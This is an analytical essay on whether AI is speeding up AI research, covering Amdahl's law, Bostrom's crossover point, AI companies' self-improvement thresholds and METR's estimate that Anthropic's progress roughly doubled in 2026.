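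Even a perfect list of human tasks might not show how close AI is to working alone. For example, AI systems doing research may never need to write a memo summarising their results if they can share information in other ways. They may also need to do things that no human researcher does now. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* adds that big research projects contain a lot of "dark matter", work that doesn't fit neatly into any category. AI might therefore do every task on the list while people are still essential.

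The answer also depends on how reliable AI has to be before it can take over a task. OpenAI found that agents working alone succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. AI could take over only the monitoring if the required success rate were 75%, and none of the three tasks if it were 90%.

Even a task that AI completes can leave work for people. Suppose a task used to take a researcher ten hours. An agent now does it in half an hour, but the researcher spends two hours explaining the task and checking the result. The job now takes 2.5 hours, so it is only four times faster, even though a list of tasks AI can do would include it. Anthropic called its bottleneck in human code review a textbook case of Amdahl's law, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

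People also move to the work that AI can't do. In a team of ten, eight people might write code while two choose experiments. If AI takes over the coding and the eight programmers leave, progress may be no faster, because two people are still choosing the experiments. If the programmers stay and learn to choose experiments equally well, the team can go five times as fast. Most teams would end up in between. Most of the gain in this example comes from the programmers' move to new work, which can take months.

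Several teams at OpenAI used to hold regular sessions to help researchers fix their experiments. Attendance fell in 2026 as coding agents took over the troubleshooting, and one team stopped its sessions to work on other improvements, according to OpenAI's first *Research acceleration* report (2026). OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' time and become the main obstacles. High-level planning still made up only a tiny fraction of the text its agents produced.

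The last human task probably won't disappear on a particular day. Suppose people at an AI company still choose experiments somewhat better than AI does, but take a week to do it. As the rest of the work gets faster, that week holds up more and more of it. The company will hand over the choice once getting AI's slightly worse answer a week earlier is at least as useful as waiting for the better one. The two options are about equally good at that point, so the handover itself hardly changes the pace. Progress could speed up quickly afterwards as AI gets better at choosing.

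When experiments take a lot of machine time, the last step to full automation can add little speed. In the example of a ten-month project with six months of thinking and four of machine time, AI that did 80% of the thinking instantly would make the project 1.9 times as fast. At 95% it would be 2.3 times as fast, and at 100% it would be 2.5 times as fast. Doing without people would then matter much less than running fewer experiments or ones that need less compute.

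Finally, AI could speed up progress substantially before it does all the work. An AI system that did 80% of the work almost instantly would produce five years of progress in one, if there were enough compute. Epoch AI notes that an intelligence explosion could "start" well before full automation, depending on the definition. METR (2026) criticized Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI research was fully automated. A company that waited for full automation before taking precautions might act far too late.

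These objections make a sudden jump at the line itself less likely, though they don't rule out a steep rise near full automation. The blogger thezvi similarly writes that recursive self-improvement won't start at one exact moment, but he still finds it useful to speak of a point where it has clearly begun, with people less and less involved and each advance helping to produce the next.

### Bostrom's crossover point

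Bostrom's *Superintelligence* proposes a line that doesn't require full automation. He calls it the crossover, the point after which a system's improvement comes mainly from its own work rather than from that of everyone else, inside or outside the company.

Bostrom treats the speed of improvement as the result of dividing the effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by its quality, by how hard the system is to improve. Suppose everyone else contributes 10 units of effort a month, and the AI's own contribution grows as it becomes more capable:

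| AI's contribution | Total effort | Gain in total if the AI's contribution doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 9% |
| 5 | 15 | 33% |
| 10 | 20 | 50% |
| 20 | 30 | 67% |
| 100 | 110 | 91% |

The crossover comes when the AI contributes 10, which is half of the total effort, with people and other outside sources supplying the rest. As the AI's share grows, more of the effort depends on how capable the AI is, so each improvement does more to bring about the next. This effect builds both before and after the crossover, and total effort doesn't jump at that point.

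The crossover can therefore come long before full automation, but it can also come later. A company whose AI did all its research would still depend on chipmakers, power stations and ideas from other laboratories. If these outside sources contributed more to the company's next model than its own AI did, the company would have automated its research without reaching the crossover. Progress could also slow after the crossover if the difficulty of improving the system grew faster than the total effort put into improving it.

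It is hard to tell whether a company has reached this point. According to OpenAI, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August 2026, counting eight hours as a workday. But an hour of an agent's time may be worth much less than an hour of a researcher's. The agents contributed more than the staff only if one agent-workday was worth more than about a third of a human one. The comparison also leaves out everyone who works outside OpenAI's research organisation.

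Adding up contributions may be the wrong approach. If a person chooses an experiment and an agent runs it, neither achieves anything without the other. One alternative is to ask how much slower the work would be without AI. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. If so, losing AI would nearly halve the company's pace. But by the same test, its staff also account for more than half of the progress, since the agents couldn't have kept up that pace alone. Bostrom's definition works well for a system that improves itself in isolation but is much harder to apply to a company where people and AI work together.

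### What the working definitions test

AI companies and forecasters have set several lines of their own. They measure different things:

| Line | What it mainly tests |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's R&D Automation Index | Autonomy on each task, then the share of work at each level |
| OpenAI's research intern | Autonomy on tasks that people define |
| OpenAI's automated AI researcher | Autonomy, including the choice of questions |
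| AI Futures Project's automated coder | Share of work: all the coding |
| AI Futures Project's superhuman AI researcher | Share of work: all the research |
| OpenAI's High level for self-improvement | How much work AI adds |
| OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement | Autonomy or pace |
| Anthropic's "two years in one" | Pace |

The index is one of three measures in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The others concern how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic rates its work on the scale that Epoch AI developed, which runs from 0 to 5. At level 0, AI adds nothing. At level 1 it is occasionally convenient, and at level 2 it speeds up parts of a task while a person reviews everything. The higher levels are the important ones here:

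- Level 3, "collaborates", means that AI is "doing large chunks under close human direction".
- Level 4, "leads", means "completing most of the task end to end from a high-level ask".
- Level 5, "autonomous", means "end to end with little or no human involvement".

Anthropic interprets level 5 more strictly than Epoch does. As Mint describes it, the AI would have to identify a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution, all without a person. The AI would therefore have to choose its own goal, whereas Epoch's wording could also cover an agent that completed an assigned task alone.

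Anthropic based its ratings on internal work records, including Slack messages. It rated less than 1% of its AI research at level 4 in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% was at level 3 or above in August, and none was at level 5.

Neither 26% nor 90% can be used as f in Amdahl's law, because the first figure leaves out all the work AI does at level 3 and the second includes work that people still direct closely. With f at 0.26, the speed-up could be at most 1.35 times, while with f at 0.9 it could be up to 10 times.

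The jump from under 1% to 26% may also exaggerate how suddenly things changed. Suppose people do 35% of the work on every task in February and 25% in August, and that a task counts as level 4 when they do less than 30%. The index would go from 0% to 100%, although the maximum speed-up would only rise from 2.9 to 4 times. The actual work is much more varied, but any count of tasks above a threshold can rise sharply when many of them start just below it. The index is good evidence that Claude needed less direction in August than in February, but it isn't direct evidence about the pace of research.

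In October 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was plausible that the company would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal. It defines a research intern as a system that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher days.

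This definition sets a low standard for autonomy, since people define the task and may help with it, and it doesn't specify a success rate. By October, OpenAI estimated that agents working alone succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and at 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks. A human intern with that record would need a lot of supervision, but interns often need it. OpenAI's claim to have an automated intern is therefore plausible, but it is hard to test and doesn't show how much faster research has become.

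OpenAI describes its next goal, the automated AI researcher, as a system that can advance deep learning and alignment research under human supervision. Fortune (2026) adds that it could set its own research questions. That would make it much more autonomous and would require research taste. But the effect on the pace of progress depends on how much choosing questions delays the work. If most of the delay comes from waiting for compute, an AI that chose its own questions might not be much faster than one that got them from a person.

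The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, defines its milestones by the human jobs that AI could take over. One milestone, the automated coder, is an AI that could replace a leading AI company's entire programming staff. By Amdahl's law, if programming were half the work, an automated coder could at most double the pace of progress. Another milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, could take over all AI research, and the project expects it to lead quickly to AI that could do all white-collar work. Thezvi reports that many people now see research taste as the main thing AI lacks. The group moved its forecasts for this milestone forward after METR's study of Anthropic.

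Of these milestones, the superhuman AI researcher comes closest to an AI that builds its own successors. It still wouldn't have to choose its own goals, because people could tell it what kind of successor to build and forbid any other. Human researchers would no longer limit the pace of the work, so the argument for a sharp change in progress applies in full, as do the objections about compute.

High and Critical are trigger levels in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for models with dangerous capabilities. In the April 2025 version, a model reached High for self-improvement if it helped OpenAI's researchers, compared with 2024, as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. If each assistant counted as a full researcher, this would double the research workforce, and with a λ of 0.6 in Jones's equation, progress would be about 1.5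 times as fast. High therefore measures how much useful work AI adds, and a model can reach it without directing its own research.

OpenAI used Critical to mean that a model could improve itself recursively, and equated this with fully automated AI research. One sign was an agent better than human research scientists. The other was producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. The two signs needn't appear together. If AI did 80% of the work almost instantly and people still did the other 20%, progress could be five times as fast.

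OpenAI declared in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached High, a tier for AI self-improvement. The system card, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes it as the first model with this rating that OpenAI has released publicly, so an internal model could have reached the level earlier. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched it on 17 November together with GPT-6.2 Sol, which stayed below High. OpenAI said it had applied its strongest safeguards yet to both models and tightened its internal security. Thezvi praised the company for admitting the rating but doubted that the precautions would be enough when they mattered most. The two models' different ratings depend on where OpenAI placed the line as well as on what the models can do.

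Anthropic's policy contains a more direct test, which is whether AI can compress two years of AI progress into one. The test doesn't depend on how much of the work AI does or who sets the goals. By Amdahl's law, AI that did half the work almost instantly could roughly double the pace, so a company could reach this threshold long before its AI built a successor on its own.

The main problem with a pace test is that its result comes late. It takes a year to confirm that a year contained two years' worth of progress. Measuring over six months gives a faster but less certain result, and at double speed a year's worth of progress will still happen in that time. A company must also work out how much of the acceleration came from AI rather than from more staff or compute. Measures of AI's autonomy and its share of the work can give earlier warning, although they are less closely related to the danger.

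Outsiders have trouble checking the pace too. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Both judgements can be right, because an early warning should come while the risk is still low.

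## What has been measured inside AI companies

The most detailed outside evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research comes from METR's study of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, from 12 August to 29 October, doing about as much work as two and a half full-time employees. They held about fifteen interviews and analysed internal data on benchmarks, compute, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

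The team hadn't expected to find much acceleration, because research tends to get harder and progress depends on growing compute. A marked acceleration would probably require some other input to grow very fast. This reasoning appears in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's summary.

### Twice the earlier pace

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3x or 3x. Team members disagreed, but most of those who worked on the project accepted this estimate.

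The main published evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to passages quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The result depends somewhat on the method. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's alternative analyses gave figures from 1.1, which would be hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host who covered the study for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, writes that almost every version gave about two, so the lowest figures seem to be exceptions.

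According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Thezvi argues that the internal models' scores continue along the steeper line, which rules out a single jump at Claude Mythos with the same rate of progress before and after it. The released models alone could fit that explanation. Adding the recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Outsiders can't test these models, so they have to trust the scores.

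### What caused the acceleration

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the change. Anthropic uses more compute every year, but it did so before October 2025 too, so compute could explain the change only if its growth had sped up.

METR guesses that AI now accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but says this is substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. Rodriguez reports that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but don't explain why it has lasted.

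The 80% is a share of the increase in pace, which is easy to confuse with a share of all progress. Suppose the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 2. If AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without it would be 1.2, so AI made progress 2/1.2, or about 1.7, times as fast. The table applies the same share to METR's whole range:

| Overall acceleration | Pace without AI's part of the increase | Effect of AI |
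|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.06 | 1.2 times |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.7 times |
| 3 | 1.4 | 2.1 times |

These figures leave out any help that AI was already giving before October 2025, because that help is part of the old pace.

One reason to credit AI is that the acceleration began around the time Claude became able to write code alone for hours. But a fast-growing company changes many things at once, and METR suspects that causes other than AI mattered most at exactly that time.

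Employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express. A few months earlier, with Claude Mythos 5, they had reported half that gain. The figures come from interviews and informal Slack polls, and METR treats them with caution.

METR has good reason to be cautious, because people badly misjudged such gains in a trial it ran in 2025. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* describes the trial, in which 16 experienced open-source developers did 246 tasks from their own to-do lists and were randomly allowed or forbidden to use AI on each one. The developers believed that AI had made them 20% more productive, but their productivity had fallen by 19%. AI tools have improved enormously since then, so the trial is weak evidence about productivity in 2026, but it does show that people can be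 wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down.

Surveys have other weaknesses. In its account of a survey on AI use, METR (2026) warns that people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately. The survey had separate questions about speed and the value of the work. These can differ a lot, since someone who does tasks ten times as fast may spend the time saved on less important ones. METR had also criticised the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, partly for its small sample and coarse questions, and concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall risk.

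Even an accurate figure of 12 wouldn't mean that research had become 12 times as fast. Suppose AI makes people 12 times as productive in 55% of the work and doesn't help with the rest. By Amdahl's law, the speed-up is

1 / (0.45 + 0.55/12) ≈ 2.0

With a sixfold gain in the same part of the work, it would have been 1.85. Staff could therefore be right that AI had become twice as helpful to them, even though the company's pace rose by only 9%.

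To avoid self-reports, Thomas Kwa of METR started from the amount of code that Anthropic's staff merge, which had risen eightfold. Kwa (2026) calculates that coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. He assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, and others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. Models can easily produce long-winded code, and Anthropic thinks the eightfold figure exaggerates the gain. A researcher's output can also double without doubling the pace of research if experiments still have to wait for compute.

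### What readers can't check

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose whether they depended on the removed material, and several of them did depend on it.

The published version includes the AECI estimate and describes the evidence behind the other findings, but readers can't follow most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure or check METR's analysis of what might slow progress. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

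Publishing everything might not have settled the matter either, because METR notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. METR also depended on Anthropic's help, with two of the company's researchers collecting data, doing analysis and commenting on the work. Anthropic withheld some information it considered too sensitive. Nothing suggests the two researchers misled METR, but a mistake in the company's own data could easily have gone unnoticed.

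Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that revealing what drives the acceleration would hurt the company commercially and show others how to go faster. This is a serious reason to withhold the details if the feedback loop works as METR thinks. But withholding them would also protect a weak finding from criticism, so the reason doesn't make the finding more credible. A second evaluator with the same access could check the work without publishing the details. Thezvi supports having the US Congress subpoena the full report instead.

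### Assistance before autonomy

Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people rather than by working fully autonomously. They saw some signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. In McCandlish's summary, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

One researcher, quoted by Rodriguez, credited some very promising discoveries entirely to the fact that "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". Here people supply the ideas and Claude makes them faster to test. If one idea in ten works and a researcher needs a week to test each, a success takes ten weeks on average. If Claude can test all ten in a week, that falls to one week, even though neither the researcher nor Claude has better research taste. The gain would be smaller if the tests had to wait for chips.

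If METR is right, a feedback loop can operate while AI remains a tool in the sense that people set its purpose. Earlier Claude models helped people build later ones sooner without having to choose their own goals or build a successor alone. This counts strongly against the idea that AI must become an autonomous creator before it can speed up its own development. METR's finding doesn't rule out a much larger change later, since a doubled pace is far from an explosion and METR didn't observe a fully automated company.

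Giving models more independence does seem to have helped, though. Anthropic reports that its engineers merged roughly the same amount of code each year from 2021 to 2024. The amount began to climb in 2025, when Claude could run code instead of only suggesting it, and climbed more steeply in 2026, when models could work alone for longer. Both times, Claude gained freedom over how to do a task, while people still decided its purpose. The "assistance" that METR describes therefore includes a lot of work by agents, and a model that could only give advice might not have had the same effect.

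### Anthropic's changing account

Anthropic had been more cautious in public. In its August risk report, the company acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. METR also read a private version, which was less definite. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the overall factor exceeded two.

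METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". It concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. This criticism seems fair, because no measurement of AI progress is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which came out in September, put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, so it didn't claim a doubling either.

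Whether the speedup is just under or just over twofold matters because Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at two years of progress in one. On METR's central estimates, progress reached that threshold if all causes of the speedup count, but AI's contribution alone made progress only about 1.7 times as fast. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the company appeared to have crossed the threshold already.

Anthropic then reached the same conclusion. According to Rodriguez, the company said in its latest filing for a stock-market listing that it had crossed its line, based on the current pace and what it expected from its next models. It had planned to have much stronger protection against theft and closer monitoring of its AI development by that point. In the filing, it said only that it was evaluating the implications. McCandlish had promised a fuller report from the company on the pace of progress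 and where Anthropic stood against its policy.

The filing adds some weight to METR's finding, because Anthropic had more data than anyone else and had said the opposite in August. But the company's judgement was partly a forecast, so it doesn't confirm that the pace had already doubled. Anthropic also had reasons to overstate or understate the pace, since appearing to pull ahead may benefit a company that is selling shares, but admitting to crossing a safety line invites demands to slow down.

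### Other explanations for the figures

Toby Ord thinks the AECI scores may contain a one-off jump, because Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models and such runs usually bring a sudden gain. Rodriguez reports that after allowing for this, Ord finds progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. For example, a rise of 19 points in a year might combine a 5-point jump with 14 points of steady progress. If steady progress used to be 10 points a year, the lasting speedup would be 1.4 times.

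METR's finding about training compute only partly answers this. Compute can grow at its usual average rate but arrive in large steps, and a short period containing one will look like an acceleration. The three later internal models are better evidence against Ord, because after a one-off jump their scores should have returned to the old slope. But Anthropic finished training all three within about four months, a short time for measuring a slope. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part of the evidence that Anthropic left in. That may well be true, but readers can't use evidence they haven't seen to choose between 1.4 and 2.

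METR also gets a figure of 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. Anthropic may have started out behind and been catching up. Suppose its scores used to rise by 10 points a year while the best scores in the industry rose by 14, and both now rise by 20. Anthropic's pace would have doubled, but the industry's would be only about 1.4 times as fast. Or Anthropic may have tuned its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals did, so its earlier scores understated their ability. Karthik Tadepalli, the GovAI economist, tested METR's result using public data. According to Rodriguez, Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on the result but ended up convinced by it.

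Several estimates of the acceleration are now available:

| Estimate | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|
| AECI scores of Anthropic's models | 1.9 (1.5–2.8) |
| METR's other analyses of the scores | 1.1–2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Ord's allowance for a one-off jump | About 1.4 |
| METR's calculation from Anthropic's private August figures | 1.97 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 (1.3–3) |

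Nearly all of the six rows point to some acceleration. But most use overlapping scores from the same company, so together they are much weaker evidence than six independent studies would be.

METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, which Chan and Huamani describe in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* as tasks a program or a language model can grade. Messier work may have improved much less. This is a serious concern because much of AI research is messy, and METR's study gives no reason to think that agents have overcome the poor judgement that Kirgis and colleagues found.

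The scores can also understate progress. METR found that AECI has sometimes risen more slowly than the real-world effects of AI. In mathematics, for example, AI's benchmark scores haven't risen much faster than before, even though AI has helped solve famous open problems.

### The cost of going faster

Doubling the pace of progress may also be expensive. If research spending quadruples while the pace doubles, each unit of progress costs twice as much. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but running agents that assist researchers also takes compute, as do the extra experiments they make possible. METR had figures for Anthropic's spending on agents, but they aren't public, so outsiders can't work out what the acceleration cost.

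Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, more than twice the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. These commitments cover serving customers as well as research, so they don't measure the cost of progress. But this pace of spending would be hard to maintain if revenue stopped growing quickly.

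So far revenue has kept up with rising costs. It grew about twelvefold in a year, and Anthropic's operating loss in the latest quarter was only 3% of revenue. AI that speeds up research can also help pay for more of it if customers want the improved models. Rising costs could therefore limit the loop, but they haven't stopped it yet.

### A faster pace or an accelerating one

An intelligence explosion requires more than a doubled pace. The pace has to keep rising. A single year of data can hide this difference, as three imaginary companies show. Each used to gain 10 points a year on a capability index, and each gained 20 in the latest year. The first had a one-off jump of 10 points halfway through the year and otherwise carried on as before. The second doubled its pace at the start and then held it steady. The third has a pace that rises continuously. The table gives the total gain in points:

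| Months | One-off jump | Pace doubles once | Pace keeps rising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 12 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 18 | 25 | 30 | 37.5 |
| 24 | 30 | 40 | 60 |

After twelve months, all three companies have made two years' worth of progress. A year later, the third has gained twice as much as the first.

If METR is right that Anthropic's current pace has doubled, the second or third pattern is more likely than the first, but it is much less clear which of those two applies. METR found signs that some growth rates had risen further recently, and it can't rule out much faster progress within six months. It saw no serious bottleneck in algorithms, data, or compute for training or experiments over the next twelve months, but it has little confidence in this part of its assessment because its view changed several times as new information arrived.

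A total can also grow faster and faster without any self-reinforcing loop. In Todd's example, the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share of it rose, and neither company had to speed up. This kind of acceleration ends once the faster company makes up most of the total. Something similar could happen within a research programme if AI greatly speeds up one kind of work and that work becomes a larger source of progress.

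Cunningham and colleagues proposed a more direct test in September, and by their calculation the loop was still too weak to sustain itself. In newer staff reports, productivity doubled between Mythos 5 and the best internal model. If research effort actually doubled too, the loop would pass the test as long as the newer model was no more than about 4.5 points ahead on the Epoch index, roughly what a doubling of efficiency adds.

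Staff reports are the weakest part of the evidence, and doubling productivity in some tasks can raise research effort by much less than a factor of two. METR's estimate shows that progress got faster, but not whether the returns parameter in the simplest model is above 1, because a feedback loop too weak to sustain itself can still produce a large one-time gain. The next few generations of models will be more informative. If they help less with research than their scores suggest, the pace should level off.

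### How forecasts changed

In September 2026, Hinton, Bengio and their co-authors warned in a GovAI paper that automated research could compress years of progress into months. After METR's study, some forecasters began treating this as the most likely outcome for the following year.

The AI Futures Project made the best-known forecast revision. In passages quoted by thezvi, its forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher, which could take over all AI research, in 2027. Eli Lifland, a member of the group, previously had a median date of around 2030. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Lifland calculated that if METR's estimate was correct, the AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the group's scenario *AI 2027*.

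Others moved in the same direction. Ryan Greenblatt, who studies risks from AI, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026 and said he had been seriously wrong. Shlegeris now puts the chance that companies will build superintelligence within a year at about one in three. Thezvi had already expected rapid acceleration, so he was less surprised. He still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%.

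These revisions are reasonable responses to a surprising result, but they add little evidence. The forecasters were reacting largely to one study of one company, and most couldn't see the study's most important evidence. If METR has overestimated the acceleration, many of the new forecasts will be wrong for the same reason.

Small differences in method also change the dates a lot. Benjamin Todd extended the trend in Anthropic's automation figures and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. But quite different curves fit the two published points, about 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August. A straight line through them reaches 51% in February 2027, while an S-shaped curve, on which the odds multiply by the same factor every six months, reaches 92%. People would still be supervising the work even at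 100% on this measure.

The AI Futures Project's forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows development much. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for such a slowdown in September, while METR's staff were still at his company. If AI companies do slow down, a superhuman researcher could arrive much later than 2027, even if the forecast is right about the strength of the feedback loop.
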